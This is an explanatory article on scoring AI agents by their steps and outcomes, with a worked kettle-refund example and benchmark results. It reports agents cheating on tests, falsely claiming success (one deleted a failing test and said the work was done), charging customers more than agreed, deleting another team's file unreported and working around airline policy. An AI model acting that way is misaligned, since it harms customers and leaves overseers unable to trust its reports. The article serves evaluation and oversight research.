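# Evaluating AI agents by their steps, and deploying them in stages when they can change records

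## How an agent acts on records, and what there is to score

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to other software so that its output can trigger actions there. A shop's agent may issue refunds, a hospital's may edit patient files, and an engineering team's may run commands on a database. Testing an agent is harder than testing a chatbot because an agent can reach the right result by a wrong or harmful route. For instance, it might refund the correct sum to someone whose identity it never checked. Evaluators therefore look at the agent's steps and what changed in the records, as well as its final message. Tests still miss failures, and an organisation can limit the resulting harm by giving an agent read-only access at first, then widening its permission to change records in stages.

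A person can throw away a wrong answer, but a wrong change to a record stays in place until somebody finds and undoes it, and other people and programs keep relying on it in the meantime.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives its instructions and the conversation so far, and chooses an action, usually by writing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software reads that request and runs the tool. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model chooses again, until the task is over or the run reaches its length limit.

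The model accesses the database only through the software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the company behind the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the model and the harness together. A score earned with one set of tools may not carry over to another.

### Reading, writing and communicating

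Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, sort an agent's actions into three kinds: reads, which retrieve information; writes, which change something; and communication, which sends a message to the user. An evaluator checks each kind differently. In their example, a customer wants to move a flight from March 5 to March 7, and the agent reads the booking, tells the customer that the change costs $50, and alters the booking. For the read, the evaluator checks whether the customer had already logged in. For the message, the evaluator checks whether the airline's policy contains that fee. For the write, the evaluator checks whether the policy permits the change and whether the customer agreed to it first.

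Cao and colleagues count handing a caller over to human staff as a write, even when the run left the database unchanged. That seems right, since the agent cannot undo the consequences of the handover. So a write is any action that changes a record or has an effect outside the agent. By that definition, an email to a third party is a write and a reply in the customer's chat window is communication, though a false reply can also do harm.

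In practice somebody has to label each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has four yes-or-no labels for the purpose:

- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes are destructive, as opposed to additive
- whether repeating the same call is safe
- whether the tool reaches outside a closed system

The defaults are pessimistic. Software that follows the standard must assume that an unlabelled tool writes, may destroy something and is unsafe to repeat.

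These labels are coarse. A refund tool is unsafe to repeat, because a second call may pay the customer twice. But it only adds a record, so it could be labeled "additive", like a tool that adds a note to a customer's file, even though it sends money out of the account. The labels are also only hints. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol warn that an untrusted supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, so any guarantee has to come from access controls.

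### States, actions and observations

A little notation makes the rest easier to state. Let s_0 be the state of the records when a run begins and s_T their state when it ends, after T actions. At step t the agent takes an action a_t and receives an observation o_t, which is either a tool's result or the user's reply. The trajectory is the whole sequence:

(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, …, s_T)

If a_t is a read or a message, then s_{t+1} = s_t. Only a write can make the two differ.

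Published versions vary. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study of where agents go wrong, leaves the observations out of the sequence. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counts the conversation history as part of the state, so even a message changes the state. Keeping the records separate from the conversation, as we do here, is more convenient when the concern is damage to records.

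The agent never sees s_t directly. It knows the records only through the observations its reads return, which may be incomplete or out of date. The trajectory that engineers store (also called a transcript or trace) doesn't normally include the states either. It logs actions, tool results, messages and any visible reasoning, so an evaluator who wants to compare s_T with s_0 has to inspect the database separately.

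### A refund, step by step

A customer-service agent at an online shop might have five tools: `look_up_order`, `verify_identity`, `read_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`. Its two rules are to verify the caller's identity before doing anything else with the account and to refund no more than the policy allows.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 1042 arrived broken, gives an email address and postcode, and asks for the full $46 back. The shop's records list $40 for the kettle, $6 for delivery, and no refund so far. One correct trajectory runs as follows.

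| t | Action a_t | Kind | Observation o_t | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `verify_identity` with the email address and postcode | read | Both match the customer on file | same as s_0 |
| 1 | `look_up_order` for order 1042 | read | Kettle $40, delivery $6, arrived nine days ago, no refunds | same as s_0 |
| 2 | `read_policy` on damaged goods | read | The shop refunds the price of the item within 30 days, but not delivery | same as s_0 |
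| 3 | `send_message` offering $40 and explaining why the $6 is excluded | communicate | The customer accepts | same as s_0 |
| 4 | `issue_refund` of $40 on order 1042 | write | The payment system reports success | one new record: a $40 refund |
| 5 | `send_message` confirming the $40 refund | communicate | The customer ends the chat | same as after step 4 |

The identity check counts as a read because it changes no order or payment record. The harness may store the fact that the caller passed for the rest of the conversation, but Cao and colleagues keep that sort of temporary information separate from the database.

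One of the six actions changes the shop's records. That is a fairly typical proportion. In the customer-service runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, writes made up 14–18% of all steps.

### Final answer, outcome and trajectory

An evaluator can score three things in a run like this one. The final answer is what the agent says at the end. The outcome is the final state of the records, s_T. The trajectory is everything that happened on the way.

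Anthropic uses the example of a flight booking to distinguish the first two. An agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, if the agent in the kettle case skips step 4 and goes straight to its confirmation, its final answer is word for word the same as in the correct run, but the customer receives no money.

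Suppose the agent skips step 0 instead. The closing message is correct and the database holds one new refund of $40, as it should, so neither the final answer nor the outcome distinguishes this run from the correct one. Only the trajectory shows that the agent would have discussed and refunded the order for anybody who knew its number. This is a corrupt success, a run that reaches the required outcome while breaking a rule or misinforming the user. Cao and colleagues found that 27–78% of reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task.

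The three objects also differ in what an evaluator needs to score them. A final answer is a piece of text, while scoring the outcome requires access to the records and a view of what they should contain. Scoring a trajectory requires the full log and some idea of what counts as an acceptable route. Defining an acceptable route is the hardest part, because a competent agent could depart from the expected one harmlessly, for example by reading the policy before looking up the order.

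Evaluators can combine all three in a single test. Anthropic sketches one for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. A program checks the outcome by confirming that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". Another check covers the trajectory and requires the agent to make calls to verify the customer's identity, pay a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained things clearly and kept to the policy text it had retrieved.

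### τ-bench, a typical test environment

Nobody wants to run such tests on real customers' orders, so researchers build simulations. One widely used simulation is τ-bench (Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark). Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024, then τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026.

The τ-bench environment has a database, a set of tools, a written policy and a simulated customer. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent does not see. Barres and colleagues describe a retail version with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, in which the agent has seven tools that write to the database and six that read from it. An airline version has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The scoring is mostly based on outcomes. After the agent and customer finish exchanging messages, a program compares the final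 database with the one the task's designers expected. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent gave the customer particular pieces of information.

In the original retail and airline tasks, only the agent can change anything. Barres and colleagues added a telecoms domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, 15 that read and 15 that write. The customer can, for example, switch off a phone's airplane mode when the agent asks. Differences between s_0 and s_T in this domain can therefore come from the customer's writes as well as the agent's.

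Scores depend heavily on the kind of task. At the 2026 release of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, text agents that reason before answering scored about 85% in a comparison with voice agents. On a new set of banking tasks, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, the best model tested at that time succeeded about 25% of the time. Giving it exactly the documents it needed raised that only to 40%, so most of its failures came from working out what to do and doing it.

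Scores on the older tasks deserve some suspicion. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50. Cuadron and colleagues found a retail task whose answer key exchanged an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids, and they published a corrected version of the benchmark. Sierra later included many such corrections in τ³-bench. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured a 40% error rate for the one in the retail tasks, with 12% critical errors.

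τ-bench has nonetheless produced some evidence on how much writes matter. Cuadron and colleagues took runs by three models and compared each with a successful reference run of the same task, counting how far the two differed in their number of writes and in their number of other actions. They then estimated how each difference affected the odds of success. One additional write too many or too few cut the odds by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and the domain. For other actions the cut was between 1% and 19%.

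Part of this large contrast follows from the scoring. A benchmark that compares final databases will fail almost any run with a surplus or missing write, while a surplus read cannot alter the database. The measure also doesn't capture what a write contains. An agent that refunded $46 for the kettle, where the policy allows $40, would make the same number of writes as the correct run and show no deviation. The result does support Cuadron and colleagues' practical suggestion to concentrate checking on the roughly one step in six that can change something.

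An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, because the same model can act differently on the same request. The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding three times in a row.

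## What a check of the final result misses

To check the final result, an evaluator reads the agent's closing message, compares the final database with the expected one, or does both. The database is much better evidence than the message, but an agent can leave it in the correct state and still have behaved in a way no shop would accept.

### What can go wrong in the kettle refund

Agents sometimes report things that did not happen. A database check catches an agent that confirms the $40 refund without paying it, but only because a refund was due. Suppose instead that the kettle arrived 45 days ago, outside the shop's 30-day limit, so no refund is due. An agent that promises $40 and never pays it leaves the database in the expected state, so the run passes even though the agent misled the customer. A database check also misses an agent that pays the correct $40 but tells the customer it paid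 $46.

False reports turn up in ordinary use too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. The deletion appeared in its logged reasoning, so anyone reading the trajectory could have caught the false report.

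The database doesn't show whether the agent checked the customer's identity or got their consent. An agent that pays the $40 before the customer agrees to give up the other $6 creates the same record as one that asks first.

An agent can also be right by luck. Suppose it never opens the refund policy and guesses that shops don't refund delivery. Its answer of $40 is correct here but would be wrong at a shop that does refund delivery. Repeating the task may not expose the problem, since an agent with a fixed habit will guess the same way every time. Changing the policy and running the task again would expose it.

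An agent can also get the correct result by cheating. If the test data contains a leftover note on order 1042 that gives the expected refund, the agent can pass by copying the figure instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent used information it would not have in the real setting. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

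Telling agents how the check works may make them more likely to cheat. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents learned in advance that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, 33% of them cheated.

Finally, result checks treat very different failures alike. For example, one agent might verify the caller, read the policy, offer $40, get an error from the payment system and stop. Another might skip the identity check and refund $46 to a stranger. Both runs leave the database in the wrong state and score zero, though the first was sound until its last step. The final records differ between the two runs, but checking them can't show which step went wrong or how much of each run was good.

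*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores every turn of a run, partly for this reason. Its grader checks whether the agent pursued the right goal, avoided waste, used the information it had and verified its results. Verification was the systematic weak point across 21 models, which no pass rate would have shown.

### How Cao and colleagues look for corrupt successes

Cao and colleagues designed an evaluation to find runs that pass when they shouldn't. It scores each trajectory on four axes:

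- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own criterion.
- Efficiency covers time, turns, tool calls and the amount of text processed, along with whether the agent made redundant calls.
- Interaction quality covers how much the user had to write, how long the agent's messages were, and whether the agent kept to the user's wishes, answered questions, used a suitable tone, referred to the right account and protected personal data.
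- Procedural integrity is whether the agent's actions and statements fit the policy, the data and each other.

The last axis consists of four consistency checks. Each compares two things that the trajectory records.

| Check | What it compares | A violation in the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Discussing the order before verifying the caller |
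| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent says about it | Telling the customer that the limit is 60 days |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did and its tool calls | Confirming a refund without calling `issue_refund` |
| Data faithfulness | Tool results and the data the agent reports | Saying that the kettle cost $46 |

Each check gives 1 if the whole run is clean and 0 if there is any violation. Two of the interaction measures work the same way: whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes (I_intent) and whether it answered the user's questions (I_qf). Cao and colleagues multiply all six by the ordinary success score U, which is also 1 or 0:

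U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

The middle four factors are the consistency checks, in the order of the table. If any factor is zero, the success doesn't count, however well the agent did on everything else. For example, an agent that invents a fee fails even if it is quick and polite.

The test covered three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged each attempt using the policy, the task's expected answer and the full transcript. In the results below, "clean" figures count only successes without a violation, and the corrupt share is the fraction of successes with one.

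| Tasks and model | Success rate | Clean success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

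On the retail tasks, Mistral beats Kimi by seven percentage points under ordinary scoring but loses by eleven when the cancelling rule removes corrupt successes. The rule also lowers consistency to between 2% and 24%, the largest relative drop, because a violation in any of the four runs fails the task.

None of the efficiency measures would have revealed the inaccurate data reporting. Mistral was the fastest model, at under 30 seconds a task, and it answered nearly every customer question, but it reported data accurately throughout in only 45% of its airline runs. GPT-5 took four to five times as long on the retail tasks, but it reported data accurately throughout in 97% of its retail runs and 99% of its airline runs.

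Cao and colleagues also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged, and found that the three models failed in different ways. GPT-5's most common violation, at 35% of its total, was an action or offer that the policy didn't allow. In another 19%, its words and tool calls didn't match, typically because the customer agreed to something and GPT-5 never made the call. Almost half of Kimi's violations were misstatements of policy, such as a 48-hour free cancellation window that the airline does not have. Mistral mostly got prices, flights and rules wrong.

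Some of these runs would have cost people money. In one, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's agreement, and charged $209 to a gift card. The benchmark's designers expected that upgrade with that gift card, so the run passed even though the customer paid $140 more than agreed. In another, Kimi changed a booking correctly but gave the departure time as 5 pm instead of 11 pm. Kimi also switched the refund to a gift card without asking when the airline's system refused the customer's chosen method. The expected database contained the gift card, so this run passed too.

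An agent's false statement can do damage after the agent has finished. In one GPT-5 run, a caller falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 retrieved her profile, which listed her as a regular customer, but handed her to human staff with a summary describing her as Gold. The database did not change, which was the expected outcome, but a member of staff who trusted the summary could have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

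### How much of the finding holds up

GPT-5 judged its own runs, which could have biased the results. Cao and colleagues manually read the runs it flagged and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, so the judge was not falsely flagging the other models to any great extent. However, they did not read the runs it had not flagged. If GPT-5 tended to overlook its own kind of mistake, this check would not have caught it, and its 27% would be too low. Missed violations also affect the figures for the other two models to an unknown degree. The retail tasks had no complete manual reading, though about 90% of the judge's findings held up in smaller checks across the study.

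The benchmark's faults are more awkward, because some of them produce corrupt successes by accident. In one airline task a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused, as it should, and then arranged a new $186 booking, which the rules do allow. The simulated customer said yes in the same message that ended the simulation, so GPT-5 had no turn left in which to book. The run passed because the database was unchanged. The judge marked it as corrupt, partly because the promised booking never happened. And had GPT-5 made the booking, the benchmark would have failed it, since the answer key allowed no new records. That would have been a failed run in which the agent did nearly everything right. (It did have one real fault, which was trying to transfer a customer who had refused a transfer.)

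Cao and colleagues describe such cases as few. Four of the 14 Mistral runs with a mismatch between words and actions had the same cause. Removing them would lower the figures a little.

A bigger question is how serious the violations are. Under the cancelling rule, a misquoted baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues cancel a run's score only for a severe breach of safety or policy. By the counts for each model, the 131 airline cases contain 178 violations. Of these, 95 were misstatements of policy or data, slightly over half, and 50 were actions that breached policy. Harmful writes must be rarer still, because a run can't pass these tasks unless the final database matches the expected one. A corrupt success should therefore not include a wrongly cancelled booking unless the answer key was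 wrong.

The share of successes that were corrupt can be roughly bounded. Each model made about 200 airline runs, which gives about 120 successes for GPT-5, 96 for Kimi and 80 for Mistral. The upper bound includes every run that the manual reading confirmed as corrupt, which is 25% of GPT-5's successes, 35% of Kimi's and 75% of Mistral's. The lower bound includes only the runs with a breach of policy compliance, which is about 11%, 15% and 29%. Even the lower figures include some offers that the agent had no authority to make and some needless transfers to staff, so they do not measure how often records were damaged.

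Both ranges support checking more than the final result, since even the lowest figure means that about one success in nine involved something the policy forbade. The higher range matters to a business responsible for what its agent tells customers. The claim that no model was reliable on more than 24% of tasks is harder to use, because a single trivial misstatement in four runs makes a model count as unreliable on that task. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

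### Evidence from other tasks and newer models

In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with different tasks and models. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, with six open-weight models on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Of 31,264 runs, 31,135 passed the tasks' own check. Liu and colleagues labelled 2,904 of the passing runs, or 9.3%, as having anomalous steps.

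They count five kinds of anomaly. An agent may continue after learning that it lacks the means to do the task, write before resolving an ambiguity, commit itself on weak evidence, write to an outside system too early, or ignore errors and move on to riskier actions. If order 1042 had contained two kettles at different prices and the customer hadn't said which was broken, refunding one without asking would be a write under unresolved ambiguity, even if the agent happened to pick the right kettle.

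A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the labels. Two people independently labelled 300 of the runs, and their final verdict matched the model's in 93.3% of cases. Labelling every run normal would have scored only slightly less, 91.7%, because 275 of the 300 were normal. The people found anomalies in the other 25, or 8.3%, which is more reassuring because it is close to the model's figure for the whole set. But when the same model relabelled the runs with a different prompt, it marked 14.8% of the test portion as anomalous, after Liu and colleagues had dropped its lower-confidence labels. A fair estimate of the anomaly rate seems to be between 8% and 15%.

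Liu and colleagues also report that 92.7% of the passing runs with high-risk evidence were anomalous. This adds little, since the labelling procedure started from those same risk signals.

These rates are lower than those on τ-bench, which isn't surprising. Most of the violations there involved misquoting a rule or a price to a customer, and none of the five kinds is aimed at that. *ClawTrack* gives a figure in between. Wu and colleagues required a run to score adequately on both its result and its steps, and they report filtering out 21.2% as lucky passes. Their step scores penalise inefficiency as well as carelessness, so some of those runs may have been only inefficient.

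For current models, the most direct evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is at 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

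Faisal defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check of free space alone would have passed that run, but a check of everything that changed could have caught the deletion.

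These percentages can't be compared with the 27–78% on τ-bench because Gray Swan counts cheating among all runs, whereas Cao and colleagues counted violations among successful runs, and most of those violations were not cheating. The estimates are also imprecise. Each variant ran only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

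That imprecision is far too small to explain the spread between models. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. So a shop that replaces the model behind its refund agent, even with another from the same supplier, can't assume the new one will take acceptable routes just because the old one did.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through cybersecurity tests, and all five took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they described this as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. To measure cheating, AISI has a language model read each trajectory in full, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the language model can miss cases.

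## Comparing the steps with a reference path or a set of rules

The simplest automatic way to score a trajectory is to write down the steps of a good run in advance and compare. That written sequence is the reference path. For the kettle refund it might be four calls, leaving out the messages to the customer:

`verify_identity` → `look_up_order` → `read_policy` → `issue_refund`

### Path matching, from strict to loose

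Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for a commercial testing service, defines three pass-or-fail comparisons:

- Exact match gives 1 if the agent made the same calls in the same order and no others.
- In-order match gives 1 if the run contains every reference call in the reference order. Other calls may come in between.
- Any-order match gives 1 if the run contains every reference call in any order, again with extras allowed.

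Exact match is the default in the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for building agents. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* recommends it for regression testing, which checks whether an update has changed an agent's calls on familiar cases. It suits that job well because engineers treat a mismatch only as a reason to investigate.

Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. F1 combines the two:

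precision = matched calls ÷ calls the agent made

recall = matched calls ÷ calls in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The evaluator also has to decide when a call by the agent matches a reference call. *AuditKIT* (2026), a testing toolkit, has a setting that requires equal arguments, one that allows extra arguments, and one that compares only the names of the tools. If only the names are compared, a $46 refund matches a $40 refund. AuditKIT pairs calls one to one, so a reference call can't match two of the agent's calls.

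Suppose that agent A makes all four calls in the reference path and also looks up another of the customer's orders, which does no harm. Four of its five calls match, so its precision is 4/5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.89. Agent B skips the identity check but makes the other three calls, so it refunds an unidentified caller. Its precision is 1, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.86, only slightly lower than A's.

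Edit distance, the number of calls you must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, is no better at distinguishing A from B, because both are one edit from the reference. *CostBench* (2025), which uses this measure, includes a run that matched none of the reference calls and still reached its goal, though at a higher cost.

In-order and any-order match both distinguish A from B, because B lacks a required call. Three more runs show where these measures fail. Agent C reads the policy before looking up the order, which is harmless. Agent D makes all four calls but verifies the caller only after paying the refund. Agent E follows the reference path and then pays the refund again.

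| Run | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one harmless extra lookup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| B: no identity check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.86 |
| C: policy read before order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: identity checked after paying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: refund paid twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.89 |

The harmless run C and the harmful run D get identical scores on every measure, and so do A and E. No threshold can separate the runs in either pair, because path matching counts deviations without distinguishing those that matter. Agent E might even score higher under Google Cloud's definition of precision, which is the share of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference. The second refund would count as appearing there, so precision would be 1.

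Adding a score for the outcome may not help. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training agents, calculates its reward as a weighted sum of a path score and a score for the final database, minus a penalty for long runs. With F1 as the path score and equal weights, A would get 0.94 and B 0.93 before the penalty. The penalty could put B ahead because A made more calls.

### What TRAJECT-Bench found

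*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applied path matching to 5,670 requests, using 1,228 tools from ten areas such as travel, finance and email. Some references are unordered sets of independent calls, such as a flight search and a hotel search for the same trip. Others are chains, in which the output of one call supplies an argument of the next.

Their exact match compares only tool names, and a separate score checks the arguments. In the kettle case, an argument check would compare the amount paid with $40, and a dependency check would confirm that the agent refunded the order it had looked up.

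He and colleagues wrote two versions of the requests that involve independent calls. The simple version states what to do, such as sorting hotels by review score, while the hard version only implies it, for example by asking for hotels "with good record".

| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Required tools included, hard | Correct final answer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% |
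| Claude-4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT5-mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude-3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% |

These models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between the columns are more useful. On simple requests, GPT5-mini is about three points behind the leaders, but on hard ones it finds the exact set of tools about a third as often. It still includes 58.9% of the required tools, so most of its failures were sets with missing or extra tools, not entirely wrong sets.

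Scores also fell as tasks needed more tools, most steeply between three and five. Some failures were redundant calls. For instance, a model asked about an airport in Zurich also fetched a list of every airport code in the world. The extra call wastes time and money, but exact match counts it as a failure, just like a missing or mistaken call.

GPT5-mini answered 38.0% of the hard requests correctly and matched the reference on 15.5%. So on at least 22.5% of the requests, it reached the right answer without using the expected set of tools. The scores don't show whether each of these runs was lucky, included a harmless extra call, or found another valid route.

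He and colleagues reduced the number of valid alternatives by removing tools that duplicated others. A shop's own system may well have two ways to find an order, in which case path matching would wrongly fail more runs. Their main tests also cover only part of what a working agent does. As *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out, the benchmark mostly has a model predict all its calls at once, with the tool descriptions supplied. An agent that would have noticed an error message and corrected itself gets no credit for that.

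### Anthropic's objection to grading the path

In its guide, Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of calls. It considers this too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect, and says that grading what the agent produced is often better. Run C in the table above is a small example of the problem.

The guide also cites a case from τ²-bench in which a distressed customer wanted to move a flight booked in basic economy. The airline's policy didn't allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it did allow cabin changes, and flight changes on better tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore proposed upgrading the booking first and then moving the flight. The test counted this as a failure, although the customer would have got the new date by paying more.

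This case is weaker evidence against path grading than it looks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the expected response was an outright refusal. The benchmark's designers had the wrong outcome in mind, or at least too narrow a one, so a test that ignored the path would also have failed the run. The case does show that designers overlook good solutions whether they specify a path or an outcome.

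It also isn't clear that the solution was good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes it as legitimate, but acknowledges that similar manoeuvres could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The system card says the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy, and reports a second version in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out modifications by any route.

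Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's score from 70.1% to 87.8%. That gain can't be attributed to the loopholes alone, because the corrections also fixed several other faults in the tasks and their grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 70% to 77.4% on the corrected tasks.

The objection rules out fixed paths as a general way to grade agents, but it doesn't apply to steps the operator requires. A shop that refunds a caller without checking their identity has a problem even if the caller turns out to be the customer, and Anthropic's own sample refund test requires an identity check. One way to decide whether a step in a reference path belongs in the test is to ask whether the operator would object to a run that skipped it but still left the records correct. The operator would object to a skipped identity check, but not to an agent reading the policy after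 the order instead of before it, so the test shouldn't require that sequence.

### Accepting more than one route

One fix is to list several acceptable paths and compare the run with whichever fits best. AuditKIT supports this but warns that the score is optimistic, because the program picks the path after comparing each one with the run. The list can also grow quickly, since three lookups that can happen in any order already make six paths.

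A partial order is more compact. It specifies only which steps must come before which others. In the kettle case, the identity check must come first and the refund last, while the order lookup and the policy check can come in either order. *AgentLens* (2026) uses a related idea for coding agents. It compares each run with a graph of states for the task, then combines that comparison with scores for whether the work moved forward or kept backtracking.

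*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark with 1,032 test scenarios, combines a partial order of required events, called milestones, with a list of forbidden events, called minefields. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a text while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must switch the service on and find the contact, in either order, before sending the message. The phone's database must then contain the right message. An agent that first tries to send, gets an error and recovers can still earn full marks.

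To score a run, a program compares each milestone with the turns of the conversation and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. It then finds the assignment of turns to milestones with the highest average similarity, among those that respect the required order. Call that average M. The final score is:

score = M if no forbidden event occurred, and 0 otherwise

Lu and colleagues used forbidden events mainly for tasks that the agent could not complete. In one, the agent had to work out a length of time but could not find out the current time. They made calling the tool that subtracts two times a forbidden event, because the agent would have had to invent the current time. GPT-4 called the tool with an invented time and scored zero.

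An agent's score depends heavily on whether a requirement is treated as a milestone or a forbidden event. Suppose the four calls in the kettle reference are milestones. Agent B skips the identity check, so it meets three of the four and scores 0.75. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which uses ToolSandbox, counts any score above 0.55 as a success, so B would pass. To fail B, the evaluator has to make paying a refund to an unverified caller a forbidden event.

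Evaluators have to think of forbidden events in advance. Agent E's second refund is penalized only if someone has listed a second refund as forbidden, but comparing all the records before and after the run would reveal it either way.

Averages like M do have a use, which is to show how far a failed run got. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, developed such a score because many models of the time succeeded at almost none of the harder tasks, and a success rate could not distinguish them. They split each task into K subgoals. If f(s_i, g_k) is 1 when state s_i satisfies subgoal g_k and 0 when it doesn't, progress at step t is the best share of subgoals met so far:

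r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ f(s_i, g_k)

For the task "put a clean egg in the microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises progress from 0 to 0.25.

Anthropic's guide also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. However, a progress score has a serious gap as a safety measure, because it records the highest value so far and nothing the agent does later can lower it. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and then refunds the wrong order keeps its score of 0.75.

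### Scoring a run in stages

People wrote the milestones for ToolSandbox. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) instead has a language model write milestones, and uses them to divide each run into stages for grading.

The model first drafts several plans for the task, typically six, without seeing the reference answer. A program discards plans that contain circular dependencies or name tools that don't exist, then keeps the milestones and ordering constraints that appear in most of the remaining plans. During grading, a milestone can count as met only after all the milestones that must precede it. When the agent reaches a milestone, the grader finds the last point that every route to that milestone must pass through, and scores everything since then. For the kettle refund, that point could be the identity check, so the grader would score the lookups, the offer and the payment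 together.

The system scores each stage on up to seven qualities, such as progress, safety and recovery from errors. A simple program grades the stage if the previous one went well. A language model grades it if the previous one went badly or the scores were uncertain, and the weakest qualities get a longer review. The system stops a run if the agent attempts a forbidden action, if a stage's quality is too low, or if 16 observations pass without progress.

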